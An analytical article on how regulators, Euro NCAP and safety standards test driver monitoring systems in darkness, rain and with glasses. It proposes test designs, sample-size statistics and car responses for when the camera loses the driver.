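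Looking at the speedometer often won't count as distraction, because in many cars the instruments are less than 30 degrees below eye level or close to the windscreen. This reduces false alarms for careful drivers who check their speed in the rain. It also means that a phone held in front of the instruments, or against the windscreen as in the Philadelphia crash, can fall outside the area the law covers.

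The rule covers single long looks but not short ones that add up. Image errors and very brief looks away from Area 3 must not reset the timer, but the manufacturer decides how brief, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds. A system with a 50-millisecond limit could still reset after a 0.2-second look at the road like the one that reset Ford's timer in San Antonio.

When the camera temporarily can't detect enough of the driver's face, the manufacturer can either have the car display a failure warning or describe the limitation in writing. *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, a page in a Tesla car manual, lists sunrise, sunset, flickering light, tunnels, and blocked or damaged infrared lamps among the conditions that can impair the system. Without a warning in the car, a driver who has read this page still can't tell when the system is failing.

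According to the regulation's preamble, the European Commission plans further requirements by July 2027. The preamble mentions repeated short distractions, mental distraction and body movements such as turning round, but not darkness or rain. However, *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, a study by the British transport research company TRL, includes a section on how well systems work by day, at night and in all weather.

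### One driver and fourteen places to look

For the ADDW spot check, a test driver looks at a series of points in the cabin and waits for a warning. The rule lists 14 zones, including the driver's lap, both knees, the glove box, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen. The test covers every zone the car has, once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, for a maximum of 28 measurements.

A measurement counts as a miss if no warning comes within 4 seconds in the faster speed band or 6.5 seconds in the slower one. These times are the normal limits plus half a second for measurement error, so the spot check doesn't use the extended limits for difficult conditions.

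After a miss, the driver tries again with a different distracting action, up to twice. The system fails the whole spot check only if it misses the first attempt and both retests at the same point and speed. Retests are reasonable because a test driver can look in the wrong place, but they make the check easier to pass. If a system missed 20% of long looks at random, it would miss three in a row 0.8% of the time, and its chance of passing all 28 measurements would be about 80%.

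The whole check requires only one driver. By default, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard or moustache, although the manufacturer may allow any of these. The night test can therefore leave out glasses, which reduced accuracy more than any other factor in the experiment by Rangesh and colleagues.

The rule defines night on a test track as the time between sunset and sunrise, so testing could start in twilight. In a simulator, night means dim surroundings in which the driver sees mainly by headlights, streetlights and the car's displays.

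Testers can skip either day or night testing if daylight does not affect the system. The rule includes no method for establishing this. The manufacturer would need results from both day and night to show that an infrared camera still works with wider pupils and reflected headlights at night. Those results could come from its own repeated tests.

The European Commission also asks for a test set-up that minimises the effects of sunlight, wind and rain. This appears in a passage about cars with moving parts, such as a folding roof, so its main effect is probably to make testers close the roof. It does not forbid testing a closed car in the rain, but nothing in the spot check requires such a test.

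Most of the evidence on difficult conditions has to come from the manufacturer, which must list the system's limitations, show how they affect performance, and provide results from repeated tests with drivers. The rule sets no minimum detection rate for those tests. The manufacturer has to prove that the system works, but only in weather and light that do not limit it.

### The same rules beyond Europe

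In March 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted UN Regulation 182 on drowsiness warnings and UN Regulation 183 on distraction warnings, both of which take the EU rules as their starting point. Each passed by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

The new UN regulations are expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (June 2026). An EU decision published on EUR-Lex describes them as binding on the EU. If the regulations keep the EU's provisions on light and weather, the same exceptions will apply in every country that adopts them.

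Cars with more automation have to meet other UN rules. The EU lets a car switch off its ADDW system while an assisted or automated driving system with suitable monitoring of its own is active.

UN Regulation 171 applies to Level 2 systems. With its fallback to head posture, described earlier, monitoring could continue on a wet night when reflections hide the driver's eyes, but it can miss a driver looking down at a phone.

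UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It requires the car to treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If the car can monitor fewer than two signs, it must warn the driver immediately, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

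This is a stricter response to missing data than the ADDW rule requires, and the monitor does not have to determine exactly where the driver is looking. But a wrong reading can still count as a sign that the driver is available, and glare could disrupt two signs at once if both come from the same camera.

Regulation 157 lists bad weather and missing lane markings among the unplanned events that require a takeover request. Its driver availability check tests whether the driver can respond, but does not measure how long they would need to understand the situation on a dark, wet road.

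### What does Euro NCAP check?

The July version of Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) covers more kinds of distraction than EU law does. To earn all the points, a car must detect long glances within three to four seconds, repeated short glances, and several ways of holding a phone, including some in front of the windscreen. The system must work in light from 100,000 lux, roughly direct sunlight, down to 1 lux.

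An unlit road can be darker than the 1 lux limit. But for an infrared camera with its own lamp, the use of lux is a bigger problem than the limit itself, because lux measures light as people see it. A halogen headlight and a white LED can give the same lux reading even though the halogen causes far more infrared glare.

The system may stop working under some obstructions, such as dark sunglasses, hats, a long fringe or a hand on top of the wheel, but it must notify the driver within ten seconds if it does. It must then keep a message on the display or repeat it about every ten minutes. This is better than a note in the manual, but the duty applies only to the listed obstructions, which do not include misted glasses or reflections from a wet windscreen.

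Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires spot checks to take place without rain or snow, with visibility above one kilometre and even natural light without strong shadows. In direct sunlight, the test driver must not drive towards or away from the sun. These requirements make results easier to compare between laboratories, but they exclude many of the conditions that make a driver's face hard to see.

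The procedure does not require any check in darkness and sets no maximum light level, so a laboratory can run every spot check by day. It could also run some at night, because natural light does not have to be daylight.

In each check, the test driver wears a baseball cap, a brimless hat, very dark sunglasses or a face mask, chosen at random. The list omits ordinary clear glasses, even though the protocol requires the system to work with them. In a separate check of the ten-second notice, a hand on top of the steering wheel blocks the camera's view.

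Euro NCAP also evaluates every car on public roads, where the test driver notes false alarms. If these are serious, Euro NCAP may withhold points. The procedure doesn't specify the weather or lighting for this drive, so it would include a wet night only by chance.

The main evidence about darkness comes from a dossier that the manufacturer submits at least two months before testing. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), also known as bulletin SD-201, suggests the following results:

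| Driver state | Detection rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 80%, or 60% for eye-only looks at the mirrors or instruments | One in 20 hours |
| Repeated short glances | 60% | One in 20 hours |
| Phone use | 60% | One in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | One in 2 hours, including alerts for other impairment |
| Microsleep | 40% | One in 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | One in 200 hours |
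| Unresponsive driver | 60% | One in 1,000 hours |

The bulletin describes these figures as indicative only and "NOT a pass criteria". They are averages across people, gaze locations and hours of driving, with no separate figures for night.

The bulletin suggests 43 test cases for detecting distraction in each of three lighting bands: below 1 lux, from 1 to 20,000 lux, and above 20,000 lux. The first band covers darkness well. The middle band includes a lit street at night, dusk, and a dull, rainy afternoon, so a manufacturer could run all 43 of that band's tests in only one of these conditions.

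To count false alerts, the manufacturer records between 30 and 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and the same amount at night. This is the most substantial night-time evidence suggested in any of these schemes. A system that gave three false distraction alerts in 60 hours would match the suggested rate of one in 20 hours, even if all three came at night. The bulletin has no category for rain, so all of this driving could take place in dry weather.

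Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) applies the same lighting range and list of obstructions to Level 2 cars. To earn points for monitoring distraction, a car must switch off its assistance within ten seconds of losing driver monitoring. This stops the car from steering for a driver it can't monitor, but on a wet night it also returns steering to someone who may be looking at a phone. At 100 km/h, the car can travel 278 metres before the assistance ends.

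While the assistance is active, the limit for a long glance can be 50% longer, for example 4.5 seconds instead of 3. The car must go back to the shorter limit in at least one situation where the driver's attention is critical. The examples of such situations include a pedestrian or cyclist nearby and a car close ahead, but not darkness or rain, so a manufacturer can keep the longer limit on a wet night unless one of the situations it has chosen occurs.

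### The United States and China

The United States has no federal rule that requires driver monitoring in new passenger cars, so in 2026 the NTSB recommended one for cars with partial automation. In 2021, Congress gave the road-safety regulator until November 2024 to write a standard for technology that detects impaired drivers, but the regulator missed the deadline. American drivers therefore have no federal guarantee that a monitoring system works at night or in rain.

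The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, partly fills the gap by rating partial automation systems. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it judged one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. To do well, a system had to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and respond more forcefully if the driver ignored its alerts. None of the rating categories covered darkness or rain.

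China has a national standard for driver attention monitoring, GB/T 41797-2022, which its delegates presented to a UN working group in April 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *WP.29 Regulatory Project*). The "GB/T" prefix marks a recommended standard, so manufacturers don't have to follow it unless another rule makes it compulsory. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft compulsory standard that would require cars with Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's hands and gaze.

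## What evidence should be required before such a system is trusted?

A driver monitoring system deserves trust on wet nights only if its maker has tested it in those conditions on many different drivers. The maker should report how often the system missed a distracted or drowsy driver, how often it gave a false alarm and how often it had no valid reading. International standards explain how to build a safety argument from such evidence, but none of those described here sets a pass mark for driver monitoring in darkness or rain.

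### Start with a claim that a test could disprove

"The system works at night" is too vague to test. A useful claim names the driver's state, the conditions, the time limit and the error rates. For example:

- On motorways at night, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, the system warns a driver who keeps looking at their lap within 3.5 seconds in at least 95% of cases, with or without clear glasses.
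- It gives no more than one false distraction warning in 20 hours of driving in those conditions.
- If it loses track of the driver's eyes, it reports this within two seconds.

The 3.5-second figure comes from EU law, and the false-alarm rate comes from Euro NCAP's guidance. The other figures are only examples. A full claim would also include the amount of near-infrared light reaching the driver's face, because lux doesn't measure near-infrared.

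The allowed miss rate should depend on the harm a miss could do. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to set such a requirement for software that detects stop signs. It starts with how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and ends with a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. For driver monitoring, the requirement should count glances instead of images, because one reflection can spoil every image of a glance. If a driver looks down for dangerously long once an hour, a system that misses 5% of these glances will miss one every 20 hours on average.

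Showing that a driver is ready to take over requires much more evidence than showing where the driver is looking. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a specification for Level 2 cars, divides readiness into being available (alert, receptive and physically able), being engaged in the driving task and intending to intervene. It cites a test-track study in which 21 of 76 participants hit an obstacle while their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had trusted the car to avoid it. A perfect gaze camera would have classified all 21 as attentive. The specification sets no technical requirements for monitoring.

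### What the safety standards contribute

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as an infrared lamp that stops working. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough. It calls their weaknesses functional insufficiencies. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) quotes the standard's definitions, in which an insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour when a "triggering condition" activates it.

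On a wet night, the triggering condition could be a reflection on a driver's glasses, and the insufficiency could be software that mistakes reflections for pupils. The insufficiency can also be in the specification. In the San Antonio crash, the timer reset after a 0.2-second look at the road because Ford had designed it to.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the ISO 21448 process. Engineers identify hazards, rate them and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They then test the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for others. One rating is controllability, which is how easily the people involved could prevent harm. If a hazard's controllability falls in the safest class, the engineers can accept the risk without analysing its causes.

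Rating controllability, or how easily a driver could control an error, could make an argument about driver monitoring circular. An engineer who assumes an attentive driver may rate a steering error as easy to control, but the monitoring is supposed to ensure that the driver is attentive. Engineers should instead rate controllability for a driver whose distraction the system has just missed.

This analysis is still needed when a part has a low rating under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that these hazards can arise even in parts that need only ordinary quality management under that standard. A carmaker might well put a warning chime in that category.

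ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It calls for a safety argument specific to each project, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed universal requirements. According to Hawkins, it requires pass and fail criteria for every test of an AI component. Developers must also report when the AI meets its safety requirements in only some conditions. For example, the engineers who decide when the car may steer itself need to know if a gaze network works only in dry weather.

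UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It uses a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use and environment. The standard doesn't cover drivers' vigilance or their ability to accept control, though it generally covers the vehicle's part in a change of control. UL 4600 therefore provides a way to structure the argument for trusting a driver monitoring system, but it doesn't provide a test of the driver.

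UN regulators already use safety cases for self-driving cars. The regulation they adopted on 24 June 2026 also requires continuous monitoring in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that a co-chair of the group that drafted it said the draft relied more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Driver monitoring could follow the same model, but someone would still have to decide which tests the safety case needs. The test programme and the responses described next are proposals, not requirements of these standards.

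### Crossing light, rain and glasses

Testers who change one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when several conditions combine. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins requires data for every workable combination of six features, including four levels of rain and three of ambient light. There are up to 1,728 combinations, so a set of 52,000 images has about 30 for each. The set contained too little heavy rain, so the example adds artificial images. These may help with training, but only tests in real water can show whether the artificial rain was realistic.

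A test of driver monitoring could use three kinds of light, three levels of rain and three kinds of eyewear, which makes 27 combinations. Testers could start with nine:

*Proposed rain level for each combination of light and eyewear:*

| Light | No glasses | Clear, dry glasses | Misted or wet glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Dry | Heavy | Moderate |
| Dark, no other headlights | Heavy | Moderate | Dry |
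| Dark, oncoming headlights | Moderate | Dry | Heavy |

The nine tests cover every pair of conditions once and include what is probably the hardest combination, at the bottom right. Each test should include attentive, distracted and drowsy drivers. If the system did badly in the hardest combination, the nine tests couldn't show whether the headlights, the rain, the glasses or all three together were responsible, so testers would need to run the neighbouring combinations too. Sunglasses need a separate test.

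The drivers need to vary as well. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) lists suitable ranges, including ages from 16 to 80, all skin tones and eye openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. When 80% closed, an eye that opens to 12 millimetres has a gap of 2.4 millimetres, but one that opens to 6 has a gap of only 1.2, so the same measurement error matters more for people with narrow eyes. The test should include these drivers in the dark and with glasses, not only in easy conditions.

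These tests need different settings. Stakeholders told TRL that everyday driving gives the most accurate data, but that testing deliberate distraction this way is too dangerous, so testers can use simulators or stationary cars instead. A stationary car under sprinklers, with headlights moving past it, could show how water and glare affect the camera. Drowsy drivers are safer in a simulator. Testers can best count false alarms on real roads on wet nights.

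### How to know the driver's true state

Testers can establish where people are looking by giving them known points to look at. In *Gaze4HRI* (2026), a study of gaze estimation for robots, people looked at nine points on a grid at each of four brightness levels. In a car, testers could measure the positions of the driver's eyes and of points on the dashboard and beyond the windscreen. Having the driver read aloud a tiny number at each point would confirm that they had looked straight at it.

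A head-worn eye tracker is a poor reference for checking a cabin camera in the dark. Salari and colleagues found that its readings also shift as pupils widen, so comparing the two could miss the same error in the camera.

Glances made on instruction are also more regular than natural ones. In Euro NCAP's spot checks, a test driver has 0.16 seconds to move their eyes to the target, or 0.48 seconds if they turn their head. These limits make a warning easy to time, but in ordinary driving a driver may squint at headlights or look back halfway. Reviewers should therefore also label natural glances in video from separate cameras, without seeing the system's output.

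Drowsiness is harder to verify. A test driver who closes their eyes on request can show whether the camera detects closed eyes, but not whether it detects the hours of drowsiness before sleep. The EU rule uses drivers' own ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that a test based on this scale measures the wrong thing. Optalert has a commercial interest in how carmakers test these systems, but drivers can indeed misjudge how sleepy they are, and being asked may wake them up a little.

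I would use the ratings alongside recordings of brain activity, which a specialist scores without seeing the system's output. If the two disagree, the manufacturer should report the system's results against each. PERCLOS from a similar camera should not be the reference, because glare could cause the same error in the system and the reference.

### How many trials are enough?

If a system misses a share *p* of distracted drivers, the chance that it makes no misses in *n* independent trials is:

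(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate consistent with zero misses at 95% confidence. A similar calculation works for one miss.

| Independent trials | Limit with no misses | Limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | 16% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

The EU's spot check for distraction warnings has at most 28 measurements. Even if the system caught every look on the first attempt, its true miss rate could be about 10%.

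The uncertainty is greater still because all 28 measurements come from one driver. Suppose a system fails for one person in ten because of their glasses or the shape of their eyes. A test with one driver has a 90% chance of including no one affected, however often that driver repeats it. With 28 different drivers, the chance falls to about 5%.

When several drivers each complete several trials, a rough correction is:

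effective trials = total trials / (1 + (trials per driver − 1) × r)

Here *r* measures how similar one driver's results are to each other, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. If 30 drivers each complete ten trials and *r* is 0.3, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. Even if the system missed nothing, the results would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3.6%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials.

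Requiring zero misses would reject many good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least once in 59 trials. A test of 181 drivers that allows up to four misses supports the same 5% limit, and this system would fail it only about 4% of the time.

A system that gives no false alarms during a test could still have a true hourly rate as high as about three divided by the number of hours tested. Euro NCAP suggests a rate of one false alarm in 20 hours for distraction, which would therefore take 60 hours without a false alarm to demonstrate. To support a claim about wet nights, all of those hours would have to be on wet nights. The suggested rate for wrongly classifying a driver as unresponsive is one in 1,000 hours, which would take 3,000 hours without such an error to demonstrate.

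### Confidence scores and missing readings

Many systems attach a confidence score to each reading. If the scores are well calibrated, readings with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. Like accuracy, calibration has to hold in each condition, not just on average.

*Illustration only: invented results for readings with 90% confidence.*

| Condition | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
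| All other driving | 9,800 | 91% |
| Wet nights | 200 | 60% |
| Total | 10,000 | 90.4% |

The system looks almost perfectly calibrated overall, but on wet nights it is wrong four times as often as its confidence scores imply. A car that relied on those scores would rarely detect that its estimates of driver state were unreliable.

Manufacturers should also report how much of the time the system has no valid reading, and how long the longest gap lasts. A system without readings for 2% of an hour could have 72 gaps of one second each or a single gap of 72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels two kilometres. They should report the miss rate twice, once excluding these gaps and once counting every distracted look during a gap as a miss.

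### What should the car do when it loses sight of the driver?

| Response | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the driver | Gives an attentive driver a chance to fix the problem, for example by wiping their glasses | A sleeping driver may not notice |
| Restrict automation | Lower speed leaves more time for mistakes | Drivers behind may not expect the car to slow |
| Request a takeover early | The driver can prepare before the road gets worse | The driver may be unable to respond |
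| Slow and stop | Works without the driver | The car becomes an obstacle if it stops in a lane |

How the car should respond depends on what the system can still detect. Euro NCAP calls a system degraded when one part of it, such as eye tracking, is completely unavailable, and non-functional when the whole system is unavailable. If only head tracking still works, the system may miss the driver looking down at a phone, so the car could require hands on the wheel and reduce its speed. If the system is non-functional, the car should ask the driver to take over.

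Handing control back to the driver can be dangerous, because the system can no longer detect whether the driver is awake. In studies reviewed in ISO's Level 2 specification, drivers took one to three seconds to grab the wheel or brake after a takeover request, but regaining stable control may take longer. If the car stops steering after a fixed countdown on a wet motorway, the driver may still be asleep.

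A takeover request is safer if the car keeps steering until the driver has responded and steered steadily for a few seconds. The response also gives some evidence about the driver that doesn't depend on the camera. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can slow down, switch on its hazard lights and stop, preferably off the road. Some Level 2 cars in the United States already do much of this for inattentive drivers, although they may stop in their lane.

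The car should request a takeover before driver monitoring fails, such as when the rain is getting heavier and confidence scores are falling, so that its camera can still check that the driver has looked up.

Carmakers should not treat a lost camera view as the moment when responsibility passes to the driver. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not move to the user while an automated system is driving.

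### Monitoring after sale and after updates

Testing before sale cannot cover every condition on wet nights, so ISO 21448 includes activities during operation, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers field data, retraining, revalidation and reapproval. For driver monitoring, cars could record warnings, missing readings and confidence scores, along with the wiper setting, outside light, speed and software version. Driving 300 cars for ten hours each on wet nights would give the 3,000 hours needed to check the rarest false alarms, but only if someone could tell which alarms were false.

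Missed detections are harder to find than false alarms because a system that overlooks a sleeping driver records nothing unusual. Manufacturers would need to review random samples of video from consenting drivers, as well as recordings from crashes and near misses. They should also track how often, and in what weather, drivers switch the warnings off, since this could reveal unreported false alarms.

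A software update can reduce total errors while increasing errors on wet nights. If it corrects 100 daytime errors and introduces 40 new ones on wet nights, the total still falls by 60. The manufacturer should run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list every condition in which the new one does worse. Some of the recordings should be new each time, because developers who keep using the same test data can end up fitting the software to it. Hawkins also recommends that people outside the development team create the data for the final checks. Recordings can't show how drivers respond to a changed warning, so changes to warnings need new trials with people.

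### Cost, infrared and the risk of withdrawing help

The cost of testing every combination looks manageable for distraction, though carmakers could object that it is too high. If 181 drivers each made one long glance in each of the nine combinations, the 1,629 glances would take about 14 hours at half a minute each, plus the time to change the light, water and glasses.

Drowsiness is harder to test, because a one-hour drive in each of the nine combinations would take 1,629 hours for 181 people. Researchers could reduce the driving time by checking the eyelid measurements in all nine combinations and testing drowsy drivers in only a few, such as dry daylight and a wet night. This would support a weaker claim, since drowsy people may behave differently in the other combinations.

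Choosing tests carefully can reduce the cost further. *Taking a statistical approach to driverless car safety standards*, a guest article in The Engineer, recommends targeting the most informative tests and checking early results for signs that a system can't reach its target. The article promotes the methods of HORIBA MIRA, which sells testing services, but the advice is sound if the rules for stopping are set before testing starts. A manufacturer can also make a narrower claim, for example by restricting hands-free driving to dry weather if it has tested the feature only in those conditions.

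The objection is stronger for regulators. In 2022, TRL could not propose an official approval test that covered a wide enough range of people, partly because so little research existed on the systems' reliability. It recommended that manufacturers supply evidence of reliability and that authorities make spot checks. This arrangement is reasonable only if the manufacturers' evidence includes tests in bad weather and the authorities can repeat some of the manufacturers' tests.

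Night tests are still useful for systems with infrared cameras. A manufacturer may need fewer night tests of whether the camera can find the driver's face, but infrared lamps don't stop pupils from widening or headlights from reflecting off glasses. Testing the same drivers by day and at night would show whether these problems matter in a particular car.

The most serious objection is that withdrawing assistance in rain could cause crashes. It would give the driver more to do just as the road becomes harder to see, and PARTS crash data show no evidence that lane assistance helps less on wet roads. However, ISO's specification cites studies of crash and insurance records that found no effect of Level 2 systems on safety. If that also holds in rain, which the specification doesn't address, restricting them would do little harm to safety on average.

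The answer also depends on which assistance the car withdraws. Emergency braking doesn't encourage drivers to look away for long periods, so it should stay on even when the camera can't see the driver. But continuous steering lets a distracted driver travel a long way before anything goes wrong. A car could prevent hands-free steering from starting in heavy rain if its monitoring hasn't passed a test in those conditions. If the rain starts while the system is steering, the car should slow down first and keep steering until the driver has clearly taken over.
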